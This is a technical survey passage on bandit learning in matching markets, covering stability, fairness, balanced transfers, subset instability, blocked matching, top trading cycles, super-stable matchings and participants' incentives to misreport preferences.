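- **Low regret:** every participant's optimal stable regret grows no faster than log T.
- **Fairness:** no participant has regret of order log T while another's grows faster.
- **High welfare:** the total payoff is at least a fixed fraction of the highest possible total.

This is a weak notion of fairness. Both schedules in the previous example count as fair because all the regrets grow like log T, even though p3's regret is 100 times as large under one as under the other.

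Without payments, the aims can conflict. Take Hosseini and Zhang's earlier example with two agents and two arms:

| Pair | Agent's value | Arm's value | Payoff of each after a balanced transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 and a1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| p1 and a2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| p2 and a1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| p2 and a2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Both possible matchings are stable. The agents prefer the one that pairs p1 with a2 and p2 with a1, and the arms prefer the other. The four participants' best stable matches are worth 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.4, or 5.3 in total, but no matching is worth more than 4.0 in total. Their combined payoff therefore falls at least 1.3 short of 5.3 in every round, so at least one participant's regret must grow in proportion to T. Cen and Shah prove the same conflict with a market of three participants on each side.

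Liu and colleagues found a different problem, in which agents can miss their best stable matches because one of them never corrects a mistake. Better exploration solves that problem, but it cannot help when the two sides want different matchings.

Welfare can also be very low, because Gale–Shapley uses only rankings, not the size of the values. If p1 valued a2 at 1,000 instead of 1.1, its ranking would be the same, and a planner who let the arms propose would still match it with a1.

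### How transfers remove the conflict

Under a *balanced transfer*, the partner who gains more from a match pays half the difference to the other. In Cen and Shah's example, an athlete who wants lessons more than the coach wants to teach offers to pay more. Transfers need not be money. When a1 is matched with p1, a1 gains 1.6 and p1 gains 0.4, so a1 pays p1 0.6 and both end up with 1.0.

Since both partners now get the same payoff from a match, the two sides no longer disagree about which matches are good. The pair with the highest payoff can match first, because neither partner could do better elsewhere. The best pair among the remaining participants matches next, and so on. If no two pairs have the same payoff, this gives the only stable matching. In the example, the two best pairs are tied but don't compete for a partner, so the stable matching is still unique, with p1 matched to a1 and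 p2 to a2.

The same procedure guarantees at least half of the maximum total welfare, measured by the current reports, because each pair it chooses can displace at most two pairs from the matching with the highest total, and neither can be worth more than the chosen pair.

The planner has to calculate the transfers from UCB scores rather than true values. This does not distort the transfers, because both partners in a pair have been matched with each other the same number of times, so their confidence margins are equal and cancel out. Cen and Shah prove that every participant's optimal regret is at most of order K²N log T / Δ², where Δ is now the smallest difference, after transfers, between any participant's payoffs from two different partners or between the payoffs from a partner and from being unmatched.

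Averaging can shrink this gap. In the example, transfers reduce the smallest gap from 0.4 to 0.1, which increases 1/Δ² sixteenfold.

The transfers also change each participant's regret target to its payoff in the new stable matching, which is 1.0 for all four. The scheme makes everyone's targets achievable partly by lowering them. Agent p1, for example, would have earned 1.1 from its best stable match without transfers, but the 0.1 it now loses every round does not count as regret.

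Some kinds of payment do not help. If every participant pays a fixed share of its value for its partner, all payoffs shrink by the same proportion, so the rankings and the conflict remain the same. If the share is 100%, every payoff is zero under the reported values, so every matching is stable and the platform can choose any of them without giving anyone a reason to leave. Cen and Shah conclude that users who stay on a platform are not necessarily satisfied with their matches.

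They also consider prices that are the same for every buyer, such as a doctor's fee. They prove that if the buyers' values have a known upper limit, there are always prices that guarantee stability, low regret and fairness. But the prices in their proof are so far apart that every patient ranks the doctors from cheapest to most expensive, regardless of the patient's own preferences. For example, with three doctors and values of at most 1, the doctors charge 4, 2 and 0, and a fixed bonus keeps every patient willing to be matched. Only one matching is stable under such prices, but it doesn't depend on the patients' preferences, so welfare may be low.

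### Understating a value to get a larger transfer

Cen and Shah assume that participants report their UCB scores honestly, and leave strategy-proofness to future work. Under balanced transfers, a participant can gain by lying. If p1 claims that a1 is worth 0 to it instead of 0.4, a1 pays it 0.8 instead of 0.6. The matching stays the same, because p2 and a2 are still the best pair and p1 and a1 are the only participants left. Over 100,000 rounds, p1 gains 20,000 at a1's expense.

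More generally, a participant that understates its value for its partner gains half the understatement, as long as the matching does not change. This gain grows in proportion to T. Gale–Shapley without transfers avoids this because it uses only rankings. The fixed prices avoid it too, since a patient cannot lower a doctor's fee by reporting a different value.

### When partners can negotiate

Balanced transfers follow a fixed formula, and the stability guarantee assumes that a pair who leave the platform would still follow it. In reality, they might agree on a different payment. Suppose p1 and a1 are worth 2.0 together, p1 and a2 are worth 1.8, p2 and a1 are worth 1.8, and p2 and a2 are worth nothing. Under balanced transfers, p1 is matched with a1 and each gets 1.0, while p2 and a2 get nothing. But p1 and a2 would both do better if they left together and split their 1.8 into 1.4 for p1 and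 0.4 for a2.

*Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) lets the planner set any payment between partners. It requires the outcome to be stable, meaning that no pair could do better by agreeing on a payment themselves. The paper relies on a theorem of Shapley and Shubik that such outcomes always have the highest possible total value. In the example, a stable outcome must match p1 with a2 and p2 with a1, for a total of 3.6 instead of 2.0.

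While the planner is learning, it will sometimes choose the wrong matching or payments. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure these errors by *Subset Instability*. For each group of participants, they take the highest total value its members could achieve by matching only among themselves and subtract the total they currently get. Subset Instability is the largest of these differences, and it is zero exactly when the outcome is stable.

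In the paper's example, a customer called Charlene can hire Percy or Quinn. Percy's work is worth 9 to her and costs him 5. Quinn's is worth 12 to her and costs him 10. The planner should match her with Percy at a price between 5 and 7. If it instead matches her with Quinn at a price of 11, Charlene and Quinn each gain 1 and Percy gains nothing. Charlene and Percy could have gained 4 together but gain only 1, so the instability is 3.

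The loss in total value is only 2. It is smaller than the instability because the total does not depend on the price. If the planner matched Charlene with Percy at a price of 8, no total value would be lost. But she would gain only 1, while she and Quinn could gain 2 together, so the instability would be 1.

### The planner can pay

Subset Instability also equals the smallest total subsidy that would make the outcome stable. If the planner gave Charlene 2 and Percy 1 when it matched her with Quinn at a price of 11, she and Percy would have 4 between them and no reason to leave. Summed over all rounds, Subset Instability is therefore what a platform would have to pay to keep its users while it learns their preferences, even if a competitor already knew them. Paying these subsidies moves the cost of exploration from the displaced agents to the platform.

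The algorithm chooses a matching and payments that would be stable if all the upper confidence bounds were the true values. Unless a confidence interval is wrong, no group can be worth more than these bounds suggest. The outcome can be unstable only because the planner has overestimated the pairs it has actually matched, and it gets new samples of exactly those pairs. If M is the total number of participants on both sides, at most n of them are present in any round, and their values lie between −1 and 1, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that:

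Expected total instability = O(M · √(n · T · log(MT)))

If everyone is always present, no algorithm can do better than about M · √(MT), which matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors. When participants belong to known types, with the same preferences within each type, the number of types replaces the M outside the square root in the upper bound. With 1,000 participants and ten types, the upper bound is 100 times smaller, because participants of the same type learn from each other's experience.

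The bound does not depend on any preference gap. When the same participants are present in every round, a slightly different version of the algorithm has a bound of order M⁵ · log(MT) / Δ², where Δ is the difference in total value between the best and second-best matchings.

Under this definition of the gap, payments can reduce the harm from one agent's near-indifference. In the earlier two-agent example, p2 lost γ every time p1 tried a2 to learn which of two nearly equal arms it preferred. If payments are possible and the arms have no preference between the agents, p2 should get a2 even if p1 slightly prefers it, because p2 gains much more than p1 would. p1's small gap then hardly matters, because the planner needs to detect only the difference of about γ between the two matchings.

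Jagadeesan and colleagues extend their approach to markets where participants cannot pay each other but the planner can subsidise them. Total instability again grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Bargaining through false feedback

The planner in this model learns from ratings and other feedback, and Jagadeesan and colleagues do not account for participants who manipulate it. Such participants could gain in every round. Suppose the planner always sets the price in the middle of the stable range, so that Charlene pays Percy 6. If Percy consistently gives feedback as if the work costs him 6 instead of 5, the stable range becomes 6 to 7 and the price rises to 6.5. Since feedback is noisy and only Percy knows his true costs, the planner cannot tell that he is exaggerating.

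Charlene could do the same by giving Percy worse ratings. If she rated his work as worth 7.5 instead of 9, and Percy were honest, the price would fall to 5.25. Either lie benefits the liar if the other person is honest, but if both lie, their match appears to be worth only 1.5, less than the 2 that Charlene and Quinn could gain. The planner then matches her with Quinn, and the total value of the market falls from 4 to 2.

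## What if the arms have no preferences, or stay busy after a match?

So far, the arms' rankings have decided which agent wins a contested arm. A processor in a data centre or a room in a student hall has no such ranking. Without rankings, no arm would leave its current agent for another, so stability rules out very few matchings and the planner needs a different goal.

In *Sequential Blocked Matching*, by Bishop, Chan, Mandal and Tran-Thanh, the planner maximises the agents' total reward. The arms, called "services", also stay busy after a match. If agent i gets arm j, nobody can have that arm for the next D(i, j) − 1 rounds. For instance, a freelancer is unavailable until a contract ends, and some employers offer longer contracts than others. The agent can take another arm in the next round. Everyone knows the delays in advance, and each agent's mean rewards sum to 1.

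### Why one fixed matching is a poor benchmark

Repeated Gale–Shapley with known preferences produces the same matching in every round, but that matching can't be repeated every round if the arms need time to recover. Suppose a single agent earns 0.36 on average from a1, 0.34 from a2 and 0.30 from a3. The delay is 4 for a1 and a2, and 2 for a3.

| Plan | Four rounds, then repeat | Reward per four rounds |
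|---|---|---|
| Use a3 whenever it is free | a3, none, a3, none | 0.60 |
| Use the best free arm | a1, a2, a3, none | 1.00 |
| Best schedule | a1, a3, a2, a3 | 1.30 |

The best fixed choice earns less than half of what the best schedule earns. The example adapts one from *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019). *Blocking Bandits* studies a single agent and also shows that finding the best schedule is computationally hard in general, even if the agent knows all the rewards and delays.

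Bishop and colleagues therefore compare the planner with the best schedule. A planner's *distortion* is that schedule's total reward divided by the planner's expected total when all agents report honestly, in the worst case over all rewards and delays. A distortion of 3 means that the planner might achieve only a third of the best total. They begin with agents who already know their preferences and report once, which separates the reward lost by relying on rankings from the reward lost through learning.

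### An honest procedure that stops being honest

For a single round, a planner can use *random serial dictatorship*, in which it draws a random order of the agents and lets each in turn take its favourite remaining arm. This order replaces a ranking shared by all the arms. *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020) describes serial dictatorship as the simplest and best-known strategy-proof procedure for such problems. An agent's report cannot affect which arms the earlier agents took, so the agent should ask for the best one left.

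The procedure remains strategy-proof when repeated every round if the arms are always free, but not if they stay busy after a match. In an example from the full version of *Sequential Blocked Matching*, p1 ranks the arms a1, a2, a3, while p2 and p3 both rank them a2, a3, a1. Arm a2 always has a delay of 2, and a3 always has a delay of 1. Arm a1 has a delay of 2 after p1 uses it and 1 after anyone else does.

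Suppose the planner draws the order p1, p2, p3 and keeps it. If p1 is honest, it takes a1 in the first round while p2 takes a2. Both arms are busy in the second round, so p1 has to take a3, and the pattern repeats. If p1 instead reports a2, a1, a3, it gets a2 in the first round, a1 in the second, and keeps alternating between them. The lie works because p2 would otherwise take a2 in the first round, whereas a1 will still be free in the second.

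If p1 values the arms at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the lie raises its average reward from 0.30 to 0.45 per round. The lie has the same effect if the order is p1, p3, p2, and no effect in the other four orders. Before the order is drawn, lying therefore raises p1's expected reward by 19%.

The planner could restore honest reporting by running the procedure only when every arm is certain to be free. But if the longest delay is 10 rounds, the planner would make no matches in nine out of ten rounds.

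### Letting one agent plan at a time

Bishop and colleagues propose *repeated random serial dictatorship* (RRSD), in which an agent fills its whole schedule before the next agent chooses anything:

1. The planner draws one random order of the agents.
2. It takes the first agent's favourite arm and gives it to that agent as early and as often as the delays allow.
3. It fills the agent's remaining rounds with its second choice, then its third, and so on.
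4. It repeats this for each later agent, using whatever times the earlier agents have left.

In the example above, an honest p1 who comes first now alternates between a1 and a2, so it no longer needs to lie. But p2 gets only a3, and p3 gets nothing in any round.

*Sequential Blocked Matching* shows that RRSD has a distortion of order √K for K arms (Theorem 4) and that no planner who sees only rankings can guarantee a better order (Theorem 2). The second result does not depend on delays. Suppose 100 agents form ten groups of ten, and each group has its own favourite among ten popular arms. One agent in each group values its favourite at nearly 1, while the other nine value each popular arm at about 0.1. All ten agents in a group submit the same ranking, so the planner cannot tell which one values the favourite most. Giving each popular arm to the agent who values it most would earn about 10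 per round, but a planner who treats identical rankings equally can earn only about 1.9.

*Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) proved that one-round random serial dictatorship achieves the √K rate when there are as many agents as arms. RRSD without delays repeats that procedure, so it achieves the same rate.

With long delays, however, Theorem 4 fails. Suppose there are three agents and three arms, and every delay is 3. Each agent values a different arm at 0.97 and the others at 0.02 and 0.01. Under RRSD, the first agent takes its favourite arm in round 1, its second choice in round 2 and its third choice in round 3, then repeats. All the arms are always busy, so the other two agents get nothing. The total is 1.00 every three rounds, but it would be 2.91 if each agent got its favourite once in that time. The same construction with K agents,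 K arms and delays of K makes the distortion nearly K, so with 100 arms the planner could get about a hundredth of the best total. The proof doesn't account for the arms that an early agent takes to fill its spare rounds.

Bishop and colleagues also conclude that planners who do not randomise have a distortion of at least order K. This cannot be true when the horizon is long and there are no delays, because such a planner could cycle through all the possible orders and earn the same average as the random procedure.

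### How much can an honest agent lose?

RRSD is not strategy-proof either. The lone agent with arms worth 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 earns 1.00 every four rounds if it reports honestly. If it ranks a3 first, the planner gives it a3 every second round and alternates a1 and a2 in the other rounds, so it earns 1.30 every four rounds.

The *incentive ratio* measures this temptation by dividing an agent's expected reward from honesty by its expected reward from the best report, when the other agents are honest, and taking the lowest value over all markets. (The published definition takes the highest value, but the guarantee makes sense only for the lowest.) A ratio of 1 means the procedure is truthful. In the lone agent's case the ratio is 1.00/1.30, or 0.77, and it approaches 0.75 as the three arms become equally valuable.

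Theorem 3 shows that RRSD's incentive ratio is at least 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, over a long horizon. For the first agent, this follows from Basu and colleagues' result that always using the best available arm earns at least that share of the best schedule's reward. Later agents face a harder problem because earlier matches leave irregular gaps in the arms' availability.

Suppose earlier matches repeat every seven rounds and leave a1 free in rounds 1 to 3 but a2 free only in round 1. A later agent values a1 at 0.51 and a2 at 0.49, with delays of 2 and 1. If the agent ranks them honestly, the planner gives it a1 in round 1, and it misses the only round when a2 is free. If it ranks a2 first, it gets a2 in round 1 and a1 in round 2. The agent therefore earns 1.00 by misreporting but only 0.51 by being honest, and 0.51 is less than the guaranteed share. The theorem averages over the random order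 of agents, but a market can have so many agents who leave these gaps that the later agent faces them in nearly every order.

Honest reporting still guarantees an agent at least half the reward it could have earned by reporting differently. When an honest agent misses a match that a better report would have brought, either it already had a better arm in that round or its own earlier use had kept the arm busy. Each match it gets can account for at most one missed match of each kind, and neither is worth more than the match it got.

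An agent may still prefer to report honestly if it cannot work out the best lie. Bishop and colleagues point out that an agent choosing a report under RRSD faces the same kind of scheduling problem that makes the best schedule hard to find. But the lone agent can easily find its lie, so the planner cannot rely on difficulty alone to keep reports honest.

### Exploring first, then asking once

When the agents don't know their preferences, Bishop and colleagues put an exploration phase before RRSD, as Liu and colleagues did before Gale–Shapley. Each agent tries each arm

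h = 2 log(2TKN) / Δ²

times, rounded up, where Δ is the smallest gap between any agent's mean rewards from two arms. In each round, the planner goes through the trials that remain and schedules as many as it can. It then waits for all the arms to become free, collects one ranking from each agent and runs RRSD on those rankings for the remaining rounds.

With T = 100,000, five arms, four agents and Δ = 0.1, each agent tries each arm 3,041 times. Even if every arm is free again immediately, this takes 15,205 rounds. If every delay is 5 rounds, each arm needs at least 4 × 3,041 × 5 = 60,820 rounds to serve all four agents.

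Preferences are much harder to learn in larger markets because each agent's rewards must sum to 1. With five arms, the rewards can all differ by at least 0.1 only if they are exactly 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With ten arms, the smallest gap is at most 1/45, so each agent would need more than 64,000 trials of each arm, and exploration would take over 640,000 rounds.

The paper assesses this procedure with two kinds of regret:

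Dynamic α-regret = α · (total reward of the best schedule) − (expected total reward when all agents are honest)

α-IC regret of an agent = α · (its expected total from the best way of reporting) − (its expected total from honesty)

"IC" stands for incentive compatible. In both definitions α is a discount on the target. Let D be the longest delay. Theorem 6 then makes three statements:

- The dynamic (1/√K)-regret is at most of order D√K log(TKN) / Δ².
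- Each agent's (1 − 1/e)-IC regret is at most of order DK log(TKN) / Δ².
- Exploration takes at most twice as many rounds as the shortest schedule that completes all the trials.

The first statement relies on Theorem 4, so it fails when delays are long and there are many arms. The second relies on Theorem 3 and becomes correct if 1 − 1/e is replaced with 1/2.

### What low IC regret promises

An agent can have low IC regret and still gain a lot by lying. Over 100,000 rounds after exploration, the lone agent in the example would earn 25,000 by being honest and 32,500 by ranking a3 first. Its (1 − 1/e)-IC regret is therefore 0.632 × 32,500 − 25,000, or about −4,500. This is negative even though lying gains the agent 7,500, and that gain grows in proportion to T.

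With α = 1 − 1/e, an agent could gain up to 58% in the long run without violating the guarantee, and with α = 1/2 it could double its reward. This guarantee is much weaker than Liu and colleagues' result for agents with one stable match, who can gain at most order log T in total.

Agents cannot manipulate the exploration phase, as with Liu and colleagues' explore-first planner. They can still lie in their final rankings, which they choose knowing how the planner will build the schedule.

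The theorem assumes that agents are *mean-based*, meaning they rank the arms by average reward so far. Without some such assumption, good exploration would not guarantee correct rankings, because even an honest agent might rank the arms at random. With h samples of each arm, the probability that any average is off by Δ/2 or more is at most 1/T, so all the honest rankings are almost certainly correct.

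### When each agent already owns an item

A planner can also respect ownership instead of maximising the total. In a *housing market*, each of N agents starts with one item, and the agents trade without money. *Bandit Learning in Housing Markets* (Lin, 2026) adds learning to this classic model and mentions home swaps and kidney exchange as applications. The items are the arms, and agent p_i starts with arm a_i.

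The benchmark is a *core-stable* allocation, in which no group of agents could redistribute the items they started with so that some of them gain and none of them lose. If no agent is indifferent between two items, exactly one allocation meets this condition. (Lin's formal definition considers only groups in which everyone gains, which can leave several allocations.)

*Top trading cycles* finds this allocation when agents know their preferences. Every agent points to the owner of its favourite remaining item. If we follow the pointers from any agent, we must eventually return to someone we have already passed, so there is always a cycle. The agents in a cycle trade along it and leave with their new items, and the rest point again. Take four agents:

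| Agent | Starts with | Ranking of items | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a1 | a2, a3, a1, a4 | a2 |
| p2 | a2 | a3, a1, a2, a4 | a3 |
| p3 | a3 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | a1 |
| p4 | a4 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | a4 |

At first p1 points to p2, p2 to p3, and both p3 and p4 to p1. The first three agents form a cycle, trade and leave. Only p4 remains, so it points to itself and keeps a4.

The procedure is strategy-proof. If p4 lies, it cannot break up the cycle of the other three, because none of them points to it. More generally, an agent always gets the best item remaining when it leaves, and it cannot prevent earlier cycles from forming without it.

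If nobody owns the items, a planner could hand them out at random and then let the agents trade through top trading cycles. This gives each possible allocation the same probability as random serial dictatorship does, according to a 1998 theorem of Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez cited in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*. Dodda and Shakya (2026), in *Inverting Top Trading Cycles*, use the theorem to calculate an allocation's probability as the share of the N! possible starting allocations that lead to it. If the agents already own the items, there is no lottery, and no agent ends up with an item it likes less than the one it brought.

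### Learning which trades to make

An agent's *core regret* is T times its mean reward from its core-stable item, minus its expected total reward. The core-stable allocation is unique, so core regret doesn't need separate optimal and pessimal versions.

Lin gives separate algorithms for markets with and without a planner. Without a planner, agents explore as in explore-then-Gale–Shapley (ETGS) until every agent has signalled that it is sure of its whole ranking. They then carry out the trades and keep the results. Core regret is of order N log T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring items in any agent's ranking.

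No decentralised algorithm that performs well in every market can improve on this order because, as in Sankararaman and colleagues' lower bound, an agent must go without its item whenever another agent tries it. But the constants are so large that with five agents, Δ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, the upper bound is over a million rounds.

The planner's version doesn't need to know T or Δ. In every round, the agents rank the items by UCB, and the planner runs top trading cycles on their rankings. Lin proves that each agent's core regret is at most of order N² log T / Δ². The proof adapts a counting argument from Liu and colleagues. If the allocation is not core-stable, at least one agent must be holding an item it ranked above a better one, and that agent gets another sample of the item it holds.

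A mistake like p3's in the Gale–Shapley market cannot keep the other agents permanently in a worse outcome, because there is no other core-stable allocation for them to get stuck in. Lin's November 2025 version has N instead of N² in this bound, but its proof counts only an agent's own mistakes, and another agent's mistake can also break up the cycle that the first agent needs.

### Can agents gain by lying while they learn?

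Lin proves no results about incentives during learning and lists the question as open. The decentralised algorithm has the same weakness as ETGS, since a single agent can keep everyone exploring.

Suppose each agent in the four-agent market earns an average of 0.9 per round from its first choice, 0.7 from its second, 0.5 from its third and 0.3 from its fourth. Agent p4 averages 0.6 during the rotation, but only 0.3 once it has to keep a4. With T = 100,000, honest agents typically stop exploring after about 32,800 rounds, and p4 earns about 39,800. If p4 never signals that it is sure, it earns nearly 60,000, while each of the others drops from about 80,200 to 60,000.

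A planner who runs top trading cycles on UCB rankings in every round does not have this problem. Lin gives no limit on what an agent could gain from other lies, but one follows from a short argument. If everyone except p4 ranks by UCB, p4 can get an item better than its core-stable one only in rounds where some other agent holds an item that it has overrated relative to a better one. Suppose p4 got such an item in a round where no other agent did this. Correcting the others' rankings would only move the items they hold up their lists, which does not change the allocation under top trading cycles. So p4 would have gained by lying when the others' rankings were correct, which is impossible because the procedure is strategy-proof.

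Whenever p4 beats its core-stable item, some other agent must therefore be sampling an item that it has overrated. By the same count as before, this happens in at most about N² log T / Δ² rounds, ignoring constants, whatever p4 reports. If p4 ranks honestly by UCB, its expected total reward also stays within that order of its target. So lying can raise an agent's total expected reward over T rounds by at most the order of N² log T / Δ². This makes ranking by UCB approximately incentive compatible for every agent, because any gain from lying, averaged over the rounds, shrinks towards zero as T grows.

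## What if both sides must learn?

In a housing market only the agents have preferences, but on a dating site or a labour platform both sides do, and a worker and a new employer may know equally little about each other. The planner then needs rankings from the arms as well as the agents, so the arms can misreport too. Roth showed that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honest reporting the best strategy for both sides.

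### The dating market

Das and Kamenica (2005), in *Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market*, simulated five women and five men who all agreed on who was most desirable. On either side, the best person was worth 10 to any partner, the next 9, and so on down to 6. The only stable matching pairs the best with the best, the second with the second, and so on. Everyone usually made the choice that looked best but sometimes made a random one, less and less often over 30,000 rounds. The table gives the share of 500 runs that settled on the stable matching:

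| How couples formed | 10% random choices at the start | 90% random choices at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides submit rankings to Gale–Shapley | 100% | 100% |
| Each woman asks one man, and each man picks from all his offers | 32% | 99.8% |
| Each woman asks one man, and men answer each offer as it arrives | 5% | 22% |

Most failures without a planner came from wrong beliefs about who would accept whom. In one run, the second-best man began with the best woman and turned down everyone else, so the other women stopped asking him. When the best woman left him for the best man, the other men each moved up a place, and he ended up with the least desirable woman. Noise in the rewards mattered much less. In the second procedure, with 40% random choices at the start, quadrupling the noise lowered the share of stable outcomes only from 66% to 60%.

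The women propose in this version of Gale–Shapley, so only the men might gain by lying. Das and Kamenica mention this and think it less likely when there is only one stable matching, but they prove nothing about lying in repeated play. In a single match where everyone else ranks correctly, nobody can get a partner better than their best stable one by lying. With only one stable matching, a lone liar in this market would therefore gain nothing once the others had learned their preferences.

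### When the arm makes the mistake

When the arms are also learning, a matching can be unstable even if every agent ranks the arms correctly. This can't happen when the arms' rankings are known, because an agent in a blocking pair must then have ranked its own partner too high. In an example from *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*, agents p1 and p2 both prefer a1 to a2. Arm a1 truly prefers p1, and a2 truly prefers p2. If a1 mistakenly ranks p2 first, Gale–Shapley matches a1 with p2 and a2 with p1, although p1 and a1 truly prefer each other to their assigned partners.

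Such mistakes stay rare if the planner runs Gale–Shapley on UCB rankings from both sides. In any blocking pair, either the agent or the arm must have overrated its current partner. By the earlier counting argument, the number of unstable rounds is therefore at most on the order of NK log T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between any participant's mean rewards from two partners.

This planner never knows whether the current matching is stable. It could instead ask participants only for the comparisons they are sure of, but Gale–Shapley needs complete rankings. If the planner fills the gaps in their rankings arbitrarily, the result is only *weakly stable*, meaning that no pair is known to block it, but one may turn out to.

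### Matchings that survive whatever is still unknown

In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, Soumya Basu uses a stricter condition that Robert Irving introduced in 1994. A matching is *super-stable* if, whenever an agent and an arm are not matched with each other, at least one is known to prefer its current partner. Such a matching is stable no matter how the unresolved comparisons turn out.

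Take the three-agent market again, and let the arms earn rewards as well. Each cell gives the agent's mean reward, then the arm's:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| p2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| p3 | 0.85, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Suppose every arm has identified its favourite agent, but the agents cannot yet tell any arms apart. Matching p1 with a2, p2 with a1 and p3 with a3 is already super-stable, because every arm has its favourite and will never want to leave. If the planner instead guesses the agents' rankings, it may match p1 with a3, p2 with a2 and p3 with a1, which is unstable.

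Basu's extended Gale–Shapley algorithm finds a super-stable matching whenever one exists:

1. Each agent proposes to every arm on its list that could still be its favourite.
2. Each arm considers all the agents who have ever proposed to it. If one is known to be better than all the others, the arm holds that agent.
3. If several could be the best, the arm rejects them all, because whichever it kept, another might later form a blocking pair with it.
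4. In either case, the arm also rejects every agent it knows to be worse than one of these top candidates, and rejected agents remove the arm from their lists.
5. The steps repeat until there are no more rejections. The result is super-stable if each agent is held by exactly one arm and every arm that received a proposal holds someone. If an agent's list becomes empty, no super-stable matching exists.

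In the example, all the agents propose to all the arms. Arm a1 holds p2, a2 holds p1, a3 holds p3, and each rejects the other agents. If a1 could not yet tell p2 from p3, it would reject both. Agent p2 would then have no arm left, and the algorithm would report failure.

In every round, the planner runs this algorithm on the comparisons that participants are sure of, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. If the algorithm finds a super-stable matching, the planner uses it. Otherwise, the planner moves to the next matching in a rotation.

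### The gap that matters

The super-stable matching in the example requires the arms to distinguish their first choices from their second, a difference of 0.3. Because a1 prefers p3 to p1, the agent-optimal matching requires p3 to distinguish a3 from a1, a difference of only 0.05.

Basu's *admissible gap*, Δ_A, captures this difference. For every set of correct comparisons that is enough to certify some stable matching, take the smallest difference in mean rewards it relies on. The admissible gap is the largest of these values, here 0.3. Basu proves that:

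Expected number of unstable rounds ≤ K + 2π²NK/3 + 96K log T / Δ_A²

The same bound applies to the pessimal regret of every agent and every arm, since everyone gets at least their worst stable partner in a stable round. With T = 100,000, the bound is about 36,900 rounds in the example. If it depended on the smallest gap of 0.05, it would be over 1.3 million. If the averages equal the true means, the planner finds the super-stable matching after about 7,100 rounds.

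The drawback of this speed is that agents p1 and p2 stay with their second choices. The planner explores only enough to keep its certificate valid, so p3 never learns that it prefers a3 to a1.

### How many unstable rounds are unavoidable

Basu's lower bound applies to any planner whose number of unstable rounds grows more slowly than every power of T in every market. Such a planner must rule out every market that gives the same rewards for all truly stable pairs but shares no stable matching with the true market. Stable matchings provide no evidence against these alternatives, so the planner must use unstable ones. For large T, the number of unstable rounds is at least about c · log T, where c is determined by the fewest unstable rounds that can provide enough evidence.

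For example, suppose there are two arms, a1 and a2, which both prefer p1, while p2 prefers a2. Rewards are either 0 or 1, and p1 gets a 1 from a1 with probability 0.6 and from a2 with probability 0.5. The planner must let p1 try a2 about 49 log T times, or roughly 560 times for T = 100,000. If no other gap is smaller than 0.1, the upper bound is about 221,000, which is more than the number of rounds and far above the lower bound of 560.

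At the other extreme, c is zero if every pair belongs to some stable matching. This happens with two agents and two arms if the agents have different favourites and each agent's favourite arm prefers the other agent. Both matchings are then stable, so there is nothing to learn.

### Stalling from either side

Basu proves no result about incentives, but under the rules a participant can sometimes gain by stalling. Suppose all three agents rank the arms a1, a2, a3 and all three arms rank the agents p1, p2, p3, so p2's stable match is a2. Let p2 earn 0.9 from a1, 0.5 from a2 and 0.3 from a3. Arm a3 prefers p2 to p3, so the planner cannot certify the stable matching until p2 reports that it prefers a2 to a3. If p2 never reports this, the rotation continues and p2 averages 0.57 per round instead of the 0.5 it would earn from a2, so its total gain grows in proportion to T.

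Agent p3 could profitably stall under explore-then-Gale–Shapley but cannot do so here. Arms a1 and a2 are known to prefer their own partners to p3, so the planner does not need to know p3's preferences. But an arm can stall as p2 does if the two sides swap roles.

### Learning from comparisons

The planners described so far rely on participants who can score each partner. *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that participants learn only which of two partners did better. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every possible partner has a positive strength θ for each participant, and partner x beats partner y with probability θ_x / (θ_x + θ_y). With strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the better partner wins 60% of comparisons.

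Their first algorithm, P2ETG, resolves every comparison for everyone on both sides and then runs Gale–Shapley. They bound the expected number of unstable rounds by the order of

(N / Δ²) · log(T / (KΔ²)),

where Δ measures the smallest gap between a participant's strengths for two partners. The constant hides the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest strengths. If one partner is ten times as strong as another, that alone contributes a factor of 100.

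The second algorithm, PrefLID, stops as soon as it can certify a super-stable matching. It lists every complete set of rankings consistent with the comparisons collected so far, finds the stable matchings for each set, and looks for a matching that is stable under all of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that it stops no later than P2ETG and that its regret is of the same order or lower. Their proof assumes that both algorithms collect comparisons in the same way, but PrefLID chooses its comparisons differently from P2ETG.

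Listing the possible sets of rankings also takes a lot of computation. With three participants on each side and no preferences known, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 sets, more than the limit of 20,000 in the experiments. With five on each side, there are over 10²⁰. PrefLID must therefore resolve many comparisons before it can search for a certificate. Basu's algorithm searches for the same kind of matching without listing the possibilities.

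Liu, Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on assigning language models to types of task, such as coding or financial questions. They did not run any models but simulated comparisons from stored benchmark scores. Each market had equal numbers of models and tasks and was run ten times, with up to 200,000 comparisons per run:

| Market size | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | PrefLID stopped after 189 comparisons, P2ETG after 864 |
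| 8 × 8 | PrefLID stopped after about 112,000, P2ETG after about 102,000 |
| 10 × 10 | PrefLID stopped in time in nine runs, P2ETG in three |

Both algorithms found the correct matching in every run, but the test was easier than a real market. Models and tasks ranked each other by the same scores, which leaves only one stable matching. The test was also adjusted so that the better partner won at least 65% of comparisons, even when the true scores were almost equal. Without that adjustment, the largest market contained near-ties that kept the algorithms from certifying any matching in time.

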